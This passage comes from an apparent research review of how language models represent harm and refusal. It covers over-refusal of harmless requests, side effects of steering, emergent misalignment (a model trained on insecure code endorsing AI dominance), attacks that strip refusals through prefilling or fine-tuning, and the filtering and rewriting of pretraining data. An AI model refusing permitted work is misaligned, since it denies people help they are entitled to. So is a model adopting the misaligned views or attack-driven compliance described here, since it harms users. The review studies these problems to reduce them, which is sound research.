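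The clusters are unsurprising because all the prompts in a task use nearly the same instruction. The main analysis also includes only 48 wrongly refused prompts, all from translation and sentiment analysis. The difference between tasks was much smaller in other models. A single direction captured 47% of the variation among over-refusal directions in Llama, compared with 80% for correct refusals. In Qwen2.5 7B the figures were 75% and 79%, and in Gemma 3 4B they were 67% and 74%. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about over-refusal is well established only for Llama.

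Their result is compatible with the learning formula. *K* compares whole prompts, so both the task and the words affect the similarity. A request to translate a threat can lie mostly among other translation requests but still be shifted far enough toward harmful ones that the model refuses it. The result is evidence against explaining over-refusal by trigger words alone, so harmless training examples may need to match the tasks in which over-refusal occurs as well as the vocabulary.

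### Repetitive refusals

A model may also learn to refuse too readily if its safety data repeats the same few refusals thousands of times. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured what share of the two-word sequences in a dataset's answers were distinct. The share was 20.5% in ordinary instruction data and 4.8%, 10.3% and 15.2% in three safety datasets, so all three were more repetitive than the ordinary data.

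To connect this with over-refusal, they fine-tuned small Llama models with different proportions of safety data. Refusal of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the mix, and to 97% when it made up all of it. But the experiment varied the amount of safety data and not its diversity, so it can't show that repetition caused the increase. A fair test would keep the harmful requests the same and vary only the wording of the refusals.

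The starting point of 63% is also puzzling, because a model with no safety examples should have little reason to refuse most of XSTest's harmless prompts. Some of the ordinary instruction data may have contained refusals, or the measure may be unusual, since the paper defines it as a "precision" without further explanation. This evidence is not enough to attribute the 63% to pretraining.

Liu and colleagues also propose a fix, an extra training term that they describe as penalising representations that vary along only a few directions. Adding it raised a model's score on XSTest's harmless prompts from 51% to 86%. But the formula in the paper rewards such representations, and in one passage they also give this as the aim. The method may well reduce over-refusal, but the result doesn't support the explanation that concentrated variation causes over-refusal.

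*Refuse without Refusal* comes closer to testing the role of wording, because it changes the parts of a refusal and where they appear. Its experiments link the refusal statement to false refusals. It also reports that changing these parts of the training answers makes almost no difference to general abilities such as arithmetic, so developers could vary their refusals without making the model much worse at other tasks.

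### The shares of pretraining and safety training

The learning formula multiplies the influences of pretraining and safety training, so researchers can't attribute, for example, 40% of over-refusal to pretraining. *K* initially comes from pretraining, while *G* comes from the safety examples. Refusals spread to other prompts only if the safety examples contain refusals and the prompts are similar to those examples. It makes more sense to ask how much over-refusal changes when researchers change one influence and keep the other fixed.

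Changing the safety data has a large effect on refusal. When Xue and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model with different sets of harmless examples, refusal on OR-Bench's hard set ranged from nearly 100% to 59%. Even if the first figure reflects poor training settings, close and loose matches still differed by 39 points on ordinary requests. Current models' low refusal rates on XSTest suggest that developers have stopped refusal from spreading to simple lookalikes, but they don't publish enough about their training to show which methods worked.

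Evidence for the effect of pretraining is less direct. The similarity that Lu and colleagues measured was present before safety training, and separating the representations at that stage reduced over-refusal even with the same safety data. Rathi and Radford's filtering experiment comes closest to testing the effect of pretraining text. Models that had seen little medical text learned to refuse medical questions more consistently. This shows that pretraining data can change how refusal generalizes, but the experiment removed a whole subject and did not separate harmful from harmless text within it.

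On present evidence, pretraining probably has more influence than safety training on which harmless requests are at risk of refusal, while safety training has more influence on how many of them the model refuses. A developer with a finished base model can therefore prevent many of these refusals by training on harmless examples that closely resemble harmful requests, as long as they also test the model on harmful requests. It is still unknown whether changing the pretraining mix could reduce the need for those examples. Neither approach would fix refusals by a separate classifier, which caused most of Opus 5's over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard set.

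## What else changes when one safety trait is steered, erased or trained?

Changing one safety trait usually changes others, but the side effects differ widely between models and methods. In several cases researchers removed most of the side effect while keeping the intended effect, so the model can't have merged the two concepts completely. Most of this evidence comes from finished chat models, so it shows that side effects exist but not whether the pretraining text caused them.

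### Side effects on other safety traits

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models with five methods. They removed refusal and reduced two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and making up facts) and two kinds of bias (stereotyped guesses about people and agreement with toxic statements from ToxiGen). After each intervention, they retested the model on their other measures of safety and ability.

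The table shows the typical size of the side effects in percentage points, across all methods and models. The score is the square root of the average squared change, so improvements and harms both raise it. Social behaviour includes sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user), favouring the developer's products, posing as a human and encouraging the user to keep chatting.

| Intervention | Social behaviour | Moral judgement | Bias | Refusal | Reasoning |
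|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusal | 12.9 | 9.7 | 2.8 | target | 0.9 |
| Reduce hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Reduce bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | target | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Removing refusal made models significantly more sycophantic, but its effect on toxicity varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse on the toxic statements, while Qwen2.5 7B barely changed. Depending on the model, steering against hallucination shifted political answers as far as 25% to the right or 28% to the left. Of 990 side effects, 515 were harmful and 343 were beneficial, but the harmful ones were larger and made up 84% of the total when weighted by squared size.

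The rows of the table are not directly comparable, because some interventions worked much better than others. Steering against bias closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, so its side effects may be small only because the steering was weak. Three of the five methods removed hardly any refusal, so the first row probably understates what else changes when a method succeeds. The social scores are also rough, since each comes from about 110 prompts and a GPT-4o judge that agrees only moderately with people.

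Part of the link between refusal and social behaviour may be direct rather than a side effect. One test checks whether a chatbot encourages a false sense of friendship. A model can avoid this by declining to act as a friend, so a model that has lost the ability to decline would do worse.

The side effects also depended on the method. In Llama, two methods that reduced made-up facts had opposite effects on the other kind of hallucination. At least some of the side effects therefore came from the direction each method found, not from a fixed relationship between the traits inside the model. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause but did not test it.

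### Keeping the trait without the safety cost

If a side effect comes from the direction used, a better direction might avoid it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested this with steering vectors for three traits: willingness to be corrected, power-seeking, and confidence in one's abilities as a text model. Steering toward these traits made models easier to attack, even though none of them is about harmful requests.

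To repair a steering vector, the researchers learned a new direction, removed it from the vector, and rescaled the vector to its original length. The removal used the same formula that removes the refusal direction from a representation. They trained the new direction to restore refusals of harmful requests, while requiring that the model's answers to prompts about the trait stay close to those under the original steering and that refusals of harmless requests not rise. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three traits and seven attack scenarios.

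| Steering | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

On average, the repaired vectors kept 105% of the intended effect in the smaller Qwen model, 113% in Llama and 88% in the larger Qwen model. In the larger Qwen model, the figure was only about 75% for steering toward the trait. The repair also worked against three kinds of attack that the researchers had not used in training. Over-refusal rose slightly compared with the original steering, by up to about four points in Llama.

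The same thing happened with conciseness, which has no obvious connection to safety. In the smaller Qwen model, the only one tested for conciseness, steering toward shorter answers raised the attack success rate by 8.0 points. With the repaired vector, the rate was 12.3 points lower than without steering, and the answers were just as short.

If researchers can remove the overlap between a trait and unsafe compliance without losing the trait, the model does not store the two in a single dimension. If it did, every push that changed the trait would also change safety by a fixed proportion, and no repaired vector could exist. The two concepts may still lie close together. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits for one trait in Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the trait fell well below its unsteered level.

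The repair probably did more than remove an unwanted component, because in both Qwen models it made attacks less successful than they had been without steering. Removing a component can itself add refusal. Suppose the first number in a vector is its effect on conciseness and the second is its effect on refusal. The vector (1, 0) has no effect on refusal, but removing the part along (0.6, −0.8) gives (0.64, 0.48), which rescales to (0.8, 0.6) and increases refusal. The experiment therefore doesn't prove Li and Kasneci's suggestion that the whole loss of safety comes from one removable component. But it does show that some vectors produce the trait without that loss, which is enough to rule out fusion.

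The experiment doesn't show where the overlap came from. It could come from correlations in the researchers' examples rather than in the pretraining text. For example, the vector for willingness to be corrected comes from comparing answers that accept a change with answers that resist it, so it may include a general tendency to comply.

### Steering during fine-tuning

Developers can also steer a model during training. In preventative steering, they add a trait's direction while fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the trait, then remove the direction afterwards. Because the direction already supplies the trait, training builds less of it into the weights. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this also changes refusal.

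They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches either hallucination or sycophancy. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering they tried. Attack success is the percentage of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer. The last column shows how strongly the model still expressed the trait, which started at 89–100%.

| Training data | Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering | Trait remaining |
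|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Scores on a general knowledge test moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the effect. For sycophancy, the effect depended on the safety test. The larger Qwen model's HarmBench score did not change, but its compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

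The fine-tuning data offers a simpler explanation for the hallucination result than strong entanglement. Without steering, attacks succeeded far more often on models trained on the hallucination data than on those trained on the sycophancy data. Learning to answer confidently without knowing the answer may also teach a model to answer when it should refuse. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the steering's effect came from preventing this damage.

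Most of the improvement in refusal came at moderate steering strengths, when the models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. Training could therefore produce the trait with much less damage to refusal, which again suggests that the two are separable. However, the trait can weaken without the score falling much below 100%, and each result comes from a single run.

### Limits on erasing a harmful concept

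Erasure goes further than steering because it aims to leave nothing in the representation that reveals the concept. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* that perfect erasure is impossible when harmful and harmless concepts are entangled nonlinearly.

One theorem concerns functions that change a representation so that the result is statistically independent of whether the text is harmful. Damage here is the average squared distance between the old and new representations. According to the theorem, the least damaging such function replaces every representation with the overall average, which erases everything else too. The theorem assumes only that the representations have finite variance and carry some information about harm.

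The theorem is false as stated. Suppose a representation has two independent coordinates, one for harm and one for topic, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Setting the harm coordinate to zero erases harm completely, keeps the topic and causes damage of 1. Replacing each coordinate with its own average, also zero, causes damage of 2. The proof wrongly treats the new representation as constant once the harm label is known, but independence requires only that it have the same distribution for harmful and harmless texts.

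A weaker limit does hold when harm is correlated with something worth keeping. In the earlier example, 80% of harmful documents were about weapons, compared with about 2% of harmless ones. After harm is completely erased, any guess about the topic must be "weapons" equally often in both groups. Such a guess is wrong for at least 7.8% of documents, little better than the 10% error from always guessing "not weapons". This loss comes from the correlation in the documents, however well the model separates the two concepts. If harm and topic were independent in the texts, erasing one would not have to affect the other.

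Even without such a correlation, erasing one concept can remove information about others if they are entangled nonlinearly. Suppose two independent features are each present half the time, and a request is harmful when exactly one of them is present. A linear probe can't detect the harm, so a linear eraser removes nothing. A complete eraser has to remove information about at least one feature, because the two together reveal whether the request is harmful.

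Yang and colleagues found a curved boundary between attacks and ordinary prompts in plots of real representations, and existing interventions often failed against new kinds of attack. That is a practical problem for linear erasure, but the failures could also come from directions computed on unrepresentative examples. Developers seldom need to erase a concept completely. Weakening it until it no longer affects the model's answers may be enough, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

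### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can cause much broader side effects than steering. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that learned to write insecure code and then endorsed AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny. Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical and financial advice.

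One proposed explanation is that pretraining text groups these behaviours together. The same villains, trolls and swindlers tend to do several kinds of bad thing, so a model may learn a general character that accounts for all of them. The narrow training data would then be easier to fit by strengthening that character than by learning a bad habit confined to one subject. Studies that Askin and colleagues cite found shared directions inside models that resemble such a character. Another explanation is that narrow training wears away earlier safety training, which would not require grouping in the pretraining text.

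Askin and colleagues tested how bad behaviour spreads across three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained models on bad answers from one combination of subject and task, then tested them on all twelve. Bad behaviour spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. Good examples from almost any combination were enough to reverse it. If models do group bad behaviours, they apparently don't do so mainly by subject.

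### Changing the pretraining mix

To test the role of pretraining, the same team built an artificial language and trained small models on it from scratch. Each prompt was a sequence of steps, and each task had two valid answers. In one task, for example, these were the last step and the first. The researchers labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither was harmful. They pretrained a model on a mixture of both, trained it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then briefly trained it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain, the language's equivalent of a subject.

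One experiment varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% and measured how far misalignment from the final training spread to other domains. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. For the hardest, it roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%. Relative to the misalignment rate in the training domain, it rose from 20% to 37%, so a stronger effect in that domain can't fully explain the increase. The pretraining mix changed how far misalignment spread, but mainly for the hardest task, which the model had not learned well.

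This is causal evidence about pretraining, but it doesn't test the grouping proposal. The experiment changed how common misaligned answers were, not how often misaligned answers to different tasks appeared together. In the standard version of the artificial data, each example's answer was chosen at random from the two, so the pretraining data didn't link misaligned answers across tasks. The later alignment stage did link the tasks by teaching the aligned answer for all of them at once, and narrow training may have partly undone that stage. A direct test would keep the share of misaligned answers fixed and vary only whether misaligned answers to different tasks appear in the same documents.

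Two experiments with real text also show that pretraining data affects later behaviour. Adding 4chan posts to the data made toxicity easier to steer away, and *Alignment Pretraining* changed how models behaved by changing the text about AI systems in their pretraining data. Neither experiment varied how often different kinds of bad behaviour appeared together.

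## What happens to these concepts when harmful text is filtered out or rewritten?

Filtering makes harmful text rarer, but if a filter also removes harmless text on the same topics, the remaining text can tie those topics to harm more closely than before. Rewriting or labelling harmful text keeps its topics in the training data. In the few direct comparisons, models pretrained on data prepared with a mix of these methods resisted attacks better than models pretrained only on filtered text. Filtering out a whole subject word by word made it easier to teach a model to refuse requests about that subject. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than two billion parameters, and almost none of it measures the overlap between concepts directly.

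### How a filter can strengthen a correlation

A corpus filter scores each piece of text and drops those that score above a threshold. Some filters look for listed words, while others use a trained classifier. *Deep Ignorance* used both to remove text about biological threats. A word list picked out documents with terms such as "pathogen", and a classifier then checked only those documents, so that harmless biology could stay. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. Developers still filter for broader kinds of content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, and mentions plans to detect individual harms.

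Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents contains 100 harmful and 300 harmless documents about weapons, and 100 harmful documents about other subjects. The table shows what three imaginary filters would leave.

| Collection | Weapons, harmful | Weapons, harmless | Other, harmful | Other, harmless | Harmful share of weapons text | Correlation of harm with weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100 | 300 | 100 | 9,500 | 25% | 0.34 |
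| After an accurate filter | 10 | 300 | 10 | 9,500 | 3% | 0.12 |
| After a topic filter | 10 | 30 | 10 | 9,500 | 25% | 0.35 |
| After a word list | 50 | 30 | 50 | 9,500 | 63% | 0.55 |

The accurate filter removes 90% of the harmful documents and nothing else. The topic filter removes 90% of the harmful documents and 90% of the harmless documents about weapons. This barely changes the correlation, but it leaves a model only 30 harmless weapons documents to learn from. The word list removes 90% of the harmless weapons documents, because museums and hunting guides name weapons openly. It removes only half of the harmful documents, because the rest use slang or hints, so most of the remaining weapons text is harmful. A filter raises the harmful share of a topic's documents whenever it removes a larger fraction of the harmless ones than of the harmful ones.

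Even the accurate filter reduces how much a model gains from representing harm separately from topic. By the formula from the section on frequency, doing so would avoid an error of 0.0174 in the unfiltered collection but only 0.0020 after accurate filtering. The correlation is weaker after filtering, but the gain still shrinks because so little harmful text remains.

### What real filters remove

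In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now tend to disclose little about their filters. They then ran seven filters on five samples of about 100,000 web documents each. The table shows the percentage of mentions of people that six of these filters removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

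| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (mostly sexual) | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list (slurs) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to popular web pages | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

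The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed women more often than men. Some of these removals may be correct, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. Others look like mistakes, since the five most frequent matches for the HateBase list included "slave" and "married to", which would catch a good deal of history and biography. The filters also flagged different text. Another classifier, Profanity Check, flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

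The last two filters select for quality and are poor substitutes for a safety filter. The one based on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those the other filters flagged as toxic.

No one judged the removed sentences by hand in that study. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters and three guard models, then asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, most often because it contained practical information. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. The students also wanted to keep political opinions and text that represents a minority group.

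The researchers oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an error rate for a whole corpus. The students also saw each sentence without the rest of its document, and they disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions. Even so, the result suggests that false alarms are common among the harder cases.

In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the Shutterstock list flagged 77% of sentences that mention transgender people and 49% of those that mention cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61% and 47%, and for Central Americans 99%. The rates are so high because they were calculated only on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. They show which filter flagged a sentence, but not how often filters remove ordinary mentions of a group. The earlier study, which started from all sentences that name a person, is better evidence that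 filters disproportionately remove mentions of women.

Filters also miss harmful text. In the same documents, one guard model found 2,948 cases of toxicity or harmful portrayal in sentences that none of the four filters flagged, though guard models make mistakes too. Real filters therefore seem to make both errors that raised the correlation in the word-list example. Neither study counted harmful and harmless documents on a single topic before and after filtering, so it is unclear how often the correlation rises.

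### Removing documents or single tokens

A filter can remove a whole website, a document, a sentence or a single token. Removing larger units discards more harmless text, while removing smaller ones requires more precise labels. Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with token filtering in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small are too weak for a test of dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

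Medical tokens can be filtered by masking or removal. Masking lets the model read the tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. In a test on mid-sized models, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. Token filtering also suppressed medical ability more thoroughly. An unfiltered model needed only about a 7,000th of the training computation to match the largest token-removal model on medical text, compared with about a 30th to match the document-filtered one.

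Filtering does not always make refusal easier to teach. Only token removal produced the gain in refusal training described earlier, about twice as many refusals of medical questions. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents did worst, refusing general requests almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford's explanation, that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, fits this pattern reasonably well. Medical words are almost new to a model trained with token removal. A model trained with masking has seen them as context, and one trained on filtered documents has probably seen some of them in documents that passed the filter. But familiarity with the words doesn't explain why document filtering led to so many refusals of general requests.

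The general requests came from Alpaca, with medical questions removed, so the test provides little evidence about harmless requests that resemble medical ones. A question about treating a computer virus would be a harder test. The experiment also avoids the main problem with harm filters, because it targeted all of medicine rather than only the harmful parts. A developer who wanted to remove only dangerous medical advice would still need a classifier that can distinguish it from other medical text.

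Labelling errors also matter when filtering tokens. Rathi and Radford found that a weak classifier can still remove a subject if developers lower its threshold, but this also removes more harmless text. *DETER* (2026), which filters flagged text and also trains the model against it, notes that a false alarm makes the model both lose a useful document and train against its content.

### Rewriting harmful pages

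*Safety Pretraining* combines filtering, rewriting, refusal training and tagging. Two classifiers score each web page from 0 (safe) to 5, and the page gets the higher score. A language model rewrites pages that score 1 to 3 so that they explain the danger or give context. Pages that score 4 or 5 become dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then articles that draw a moral lesson. In one example of rewriting, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and child about racism. Tagging inserts a tag at random places in unsafe text, so the model learns to predict the tag where text is unsafe. While the model writes an answer, a search procedure can then discard the candidates most likely to lead to the tag.

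Rewriting flagged documents can work better than deleting them when the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose a developer uses the word list from the earlier example but rewrites the flagged documents, and every rewritten version is harmless. The collection then has 50 harmful and 350 harmless documents about weapons. The harmful share of weapons text falls to 12.5% and the correlation falls to 0.24, whereas deletion raised them to 63% and 0.55. The filter makes the same errors in both cases, but rewriting keeps the wrongly flagged documents in the collection as harmless text about weapons.

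The researchers added the steps one at a time to models with 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary safety training, they fine-tuned each model on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
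| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 23.0% |
| With tags and the search procedure | 8.3% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly less safe. *Safety Pretraining* suggests that the model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. That is plausible, but the filter also removed pages with only mild problems, so the model lost much more than harmful text. The later gains also don't show that the model separated harm from topic more cleanly, since refusal dialogues teach refusal directly.

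These dialogues could create a new problem by tying sensitive topics to refusal. To check, the researchers gave the models 300 harmless requests on controversial subjects, taken from a test called PHTest. The safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the standard one, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest downside from over-refusal.

### When to introduce the changes

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same rewritten text, refusals and tags but varied when they added them to training. One model received this material from the start of its 600 billion training tokens, another after 20% and a third after 60%. The second and third models trained only on safe pages until then, and a fourth trained only on safe pages throughout.

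The base model trained only on safe pages was again the least safe with ordinary text generation. Starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest base models. The search procedure that avoids the tag worked best when the tags were there from the start.

The researchers also trained probes to separate web pages that GPT-4o-mini rated safe from those it rated unsafe. The probes did better when the changes began earlier, slightly without tags and by more with them. This is some of the most direct evidence that changing the pretraining text affects how a model represents harm, but it has three weaknesses.

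- Safe and unsafe pages also differ in topic, so the probes may partly detect topic.
- A model trained with tags has practised predicting a marker that appears only in unsafe text, so some improvement is almost guaranteed.
- An earlier start also means more rewritten text. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this text didn't always make a model safer, but that argument doesn't cover the probes, which improved with every earlier start.

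The models with the cleanest separation were not the safest under ordinary generation, so a model may represent harm more clearly without behaving more safely. Starting early slightly reduced refusals of ordinary Alpaca requests, but slightly increased them when the search procedure was used. In that case, the remaining answers were more helpful.

### Removing the toxicity but keeping the meaning

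*Safety Pretraining* changes what harmful pages convey, whereas Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tried to reduce toxicity while keeping the meaning. They fine-tuned a small model on hate speech and had a larger model rewrite the same texts. As the larger model generated each word, they lowered its scores for words that the small model favoured much more strongly. They produced several versions of each text and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with a meaning close to the original.

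Four existing models became much less toxic after fine-tuning on the rewritten texts. For Llama 2 7B, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 59% to 16%. But the perplexity of its text rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and the variety of its word pairs fell by about half.

Shao and colleagues present their rewriting method as a way to clean pretraining data, but they didn't pretrain a model on the rewritten text. They also didn't compare fine-tuning on it with fine-tuning on ordinary civil text, which might have reduced toxicity too. If a rewritten insult keeps its meaning, it may still express contempt for a group in polite words. Such text could help a model separate harmfulness from toxicity, because it is harmful without being rude, but it would not make the training data harmless. The study did not test whether the models' representations of the two concepts changed.

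### Labelling safe and unsafe passages

*Beyond Safe Data* keeps the original text and adds a verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. Each verdict applies to the passage just before it, unlike the randomly placed tags in *Safety Pretraining*.

The paper uses an artificial world of drugs and their effects to show why removing harmful text may not be enough. Saying that a drug leads to heart failure counts as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects. Saying that heart failure can be caused by this drug counts as harmful, because a poisoner could use it to choose a drug. The researchers pretrained small models on different versions of this text, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and then attacked them in two ways, by writing the start of the model's answer and by fine-tuning the model on harmless data.

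| Pretraining text | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about unsafe effects removed | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Harmful statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing only the harmful statements left much of the danger, because models could reverse the harmless ones to answer harmful questions. Removing everything about unsafe effects stopped the attacks but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the test included questions about side effects that the filter had deleted. Accuracy was 75% with verdicts. Rewriting did worse than filtering here, probably because a warning that a drug causes heart failure still contains the drug's name.

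In an experiment on real web text, a model trained with verdicts throughout recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% when verdicts were added only after pretraining. However, when it flagged an answer as unsafe, it was correct slightly less often (95% of the time, compared with 98%).

The verdicts also depend on the classifier's accuracy, and *Beyond Safe Data* used the smallest version of Qwen3Guard. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, a much larger version flagged a quarter of the harmless English sentences that resembled hate speech. If the small version makes similar mistakes, a model pretrained on its verdicts may learn to associate harmless identity words with danger before safety training begins.

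### Why removing text has opposite effects

Li and colleagues found that models pretrained on some toxic text were easier to detoxify, and *Safety Pretraining* found that a model trained only on safe pages was easier to attack. In contrast, Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text made refusal easier to teach. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since the main models had between 1 and 1.8 billion parameters.

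The studies gave their models different tasks. Unfamiliar words are enough for a model to recognise medical text, but not toxicity or harmful intent. Harmful intent can appear in almost any subject and in ordinary words, so a model trained only on safe pages has seen the words but few examples of them used for a harmful purpose.

The studies also used different measures. Rathi and Radford counted refusals of plain questions, Li and colleagues mainly scored the toxicity of generated text, and *Safety Pretraining* measured compliance after further fine-tuning. A model whose refusals are easy to teach but also easy to undo could do well on the first measure and badly on the last.

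The artificial drug world reproduces both of the apparently conflicting results in one setting. Removing a whole subject gave the researchers control over it but also removed its harmless uses, while removing only the harmful statements left the model able to infer what was missing. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. Such a model would probably be worse than an unfiltered one at refusing questions about poisoning someone while still answering questions about side effects, though no one seems to have tested this with real text.

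## Could rebalancing the pretraining data separate the concepts?

Rebalancing could probably make harm easier to distinguish from topic and tone, but the best evidence comes from experiments on gender, not safety. In those experiments, changing which words appeared together in the pretraining text weakened some of the models' stereotypes with little loss in their other abilities. Harm is harder to rebalance because a program can't simply swap one word for another, and because many different words tie harm to particular topics.

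### Adding, swapping and reweighting

The most direct method is to add text that combines features rarely found together, such as harmless text on dangerous topics or polite text with harmful aims. Dixon and colleagues did this for a toxicity classifier by adding harmless passages with identity terms. Pretraining would need far more text. For *Alignment Pretraining*, language models wrote about 15 million documents, or 11 billion tokens. The researchers split these between two models, and they made up about 1% of each model's training data. One percent of a training set the size of the smaller Olmo 3 model's would be 59 billion tokens.

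The effect of rebalancing depends on which combination is rare. Harmless pages on dangerous subjects may already outnumber harmful pages, by Mendu and colleagues' estimates. Suppose that three pages in 100 are harmful, all on dangerous subjects, and seven more discuss those subjects harmlessly. The table shows the effect of adding one page. As before, the error from guessing harm by subject equals what a model would gain by representing harm separately.

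| Pages | Correlation of harm with dangerous subjects | Error from guessing harm by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Original 100 | 0.53 | 0.0210 |
| One more harmless page on a dangerous subject | 0.50 | 0.0216 |
| One harmful page on an ordinary subject | 0.44 | 0.0306 |

Adding the harmless page increases the incentive by 3%, and adding the harmful page increases it by 46%. The combination missing from the data is harmful text on ordinary subjects, such as fraudulent letters, though most developers would rather add the harmless page. Adding such letters also teaches the model to write them, so the developer would have to label them or rely on later training to stop the model from writing them. Removing the correlation completely would take about 39 such harmful pages for every 100 pages in the original set, so a developer could realistically only reduce it.

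Another method is to swap words, for example turning "women like shopping" into "men like shopping". The developer can replace the original or keep both versions. Keeping both makes "women" and "men" appear equally often near every other word, including words nobody thought to check. This suits gender because English has many pairs of words that differ only in gender, but there are no such pairs for harm. Changing "kill a person" to "kill a Python process" removes the harm but also changes the topic. Tone is a better candidate, since a language model can rewrite a blunt question politely without changing what it asks, or make a courteous fraud letter rude.

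Reweighting needs no new text. The developer trains more on documents with rare combinations and less on documents with common ones. To make harm and topic independent, each document gets the weight

weight = P(its harm label) × P(its topic label) ÷ P(both labels together)

In the earlier example, the 8% of documents that were both harmful and about weapons would count one-eighth as much as before. Harmless documents about weapons and harmful documents on other subjects would count 4.5 times as much.

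These weights magnify a classifier's mistakes. If it mislabels a tenth of the harmful weapons documents as harmless and makes no other errors, 29% of the weapons documents it labels harmless are actually harmful, and training now emphasises them. Reweighting also can't supply a combination that is missing from the text. In the set of 100 pages above, weights can make harm independent of subject only by discarding all the harmful pages or all the pages on ordinary subjects.

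### Swapping gender, race and age

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) tested word swapping on a large pretraining corpus in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. They paid 524 people to change a person's gender, race or age in short texts while keeping everything else consistent. They trained a model on the resulting 98,583 pairs, then used it to change one demographic reference in each 256-token stretch of the corpus, without changing the corpus's size. They left words like "surgeon" and "pink" alone because they wanted to break the link between such words and gender.

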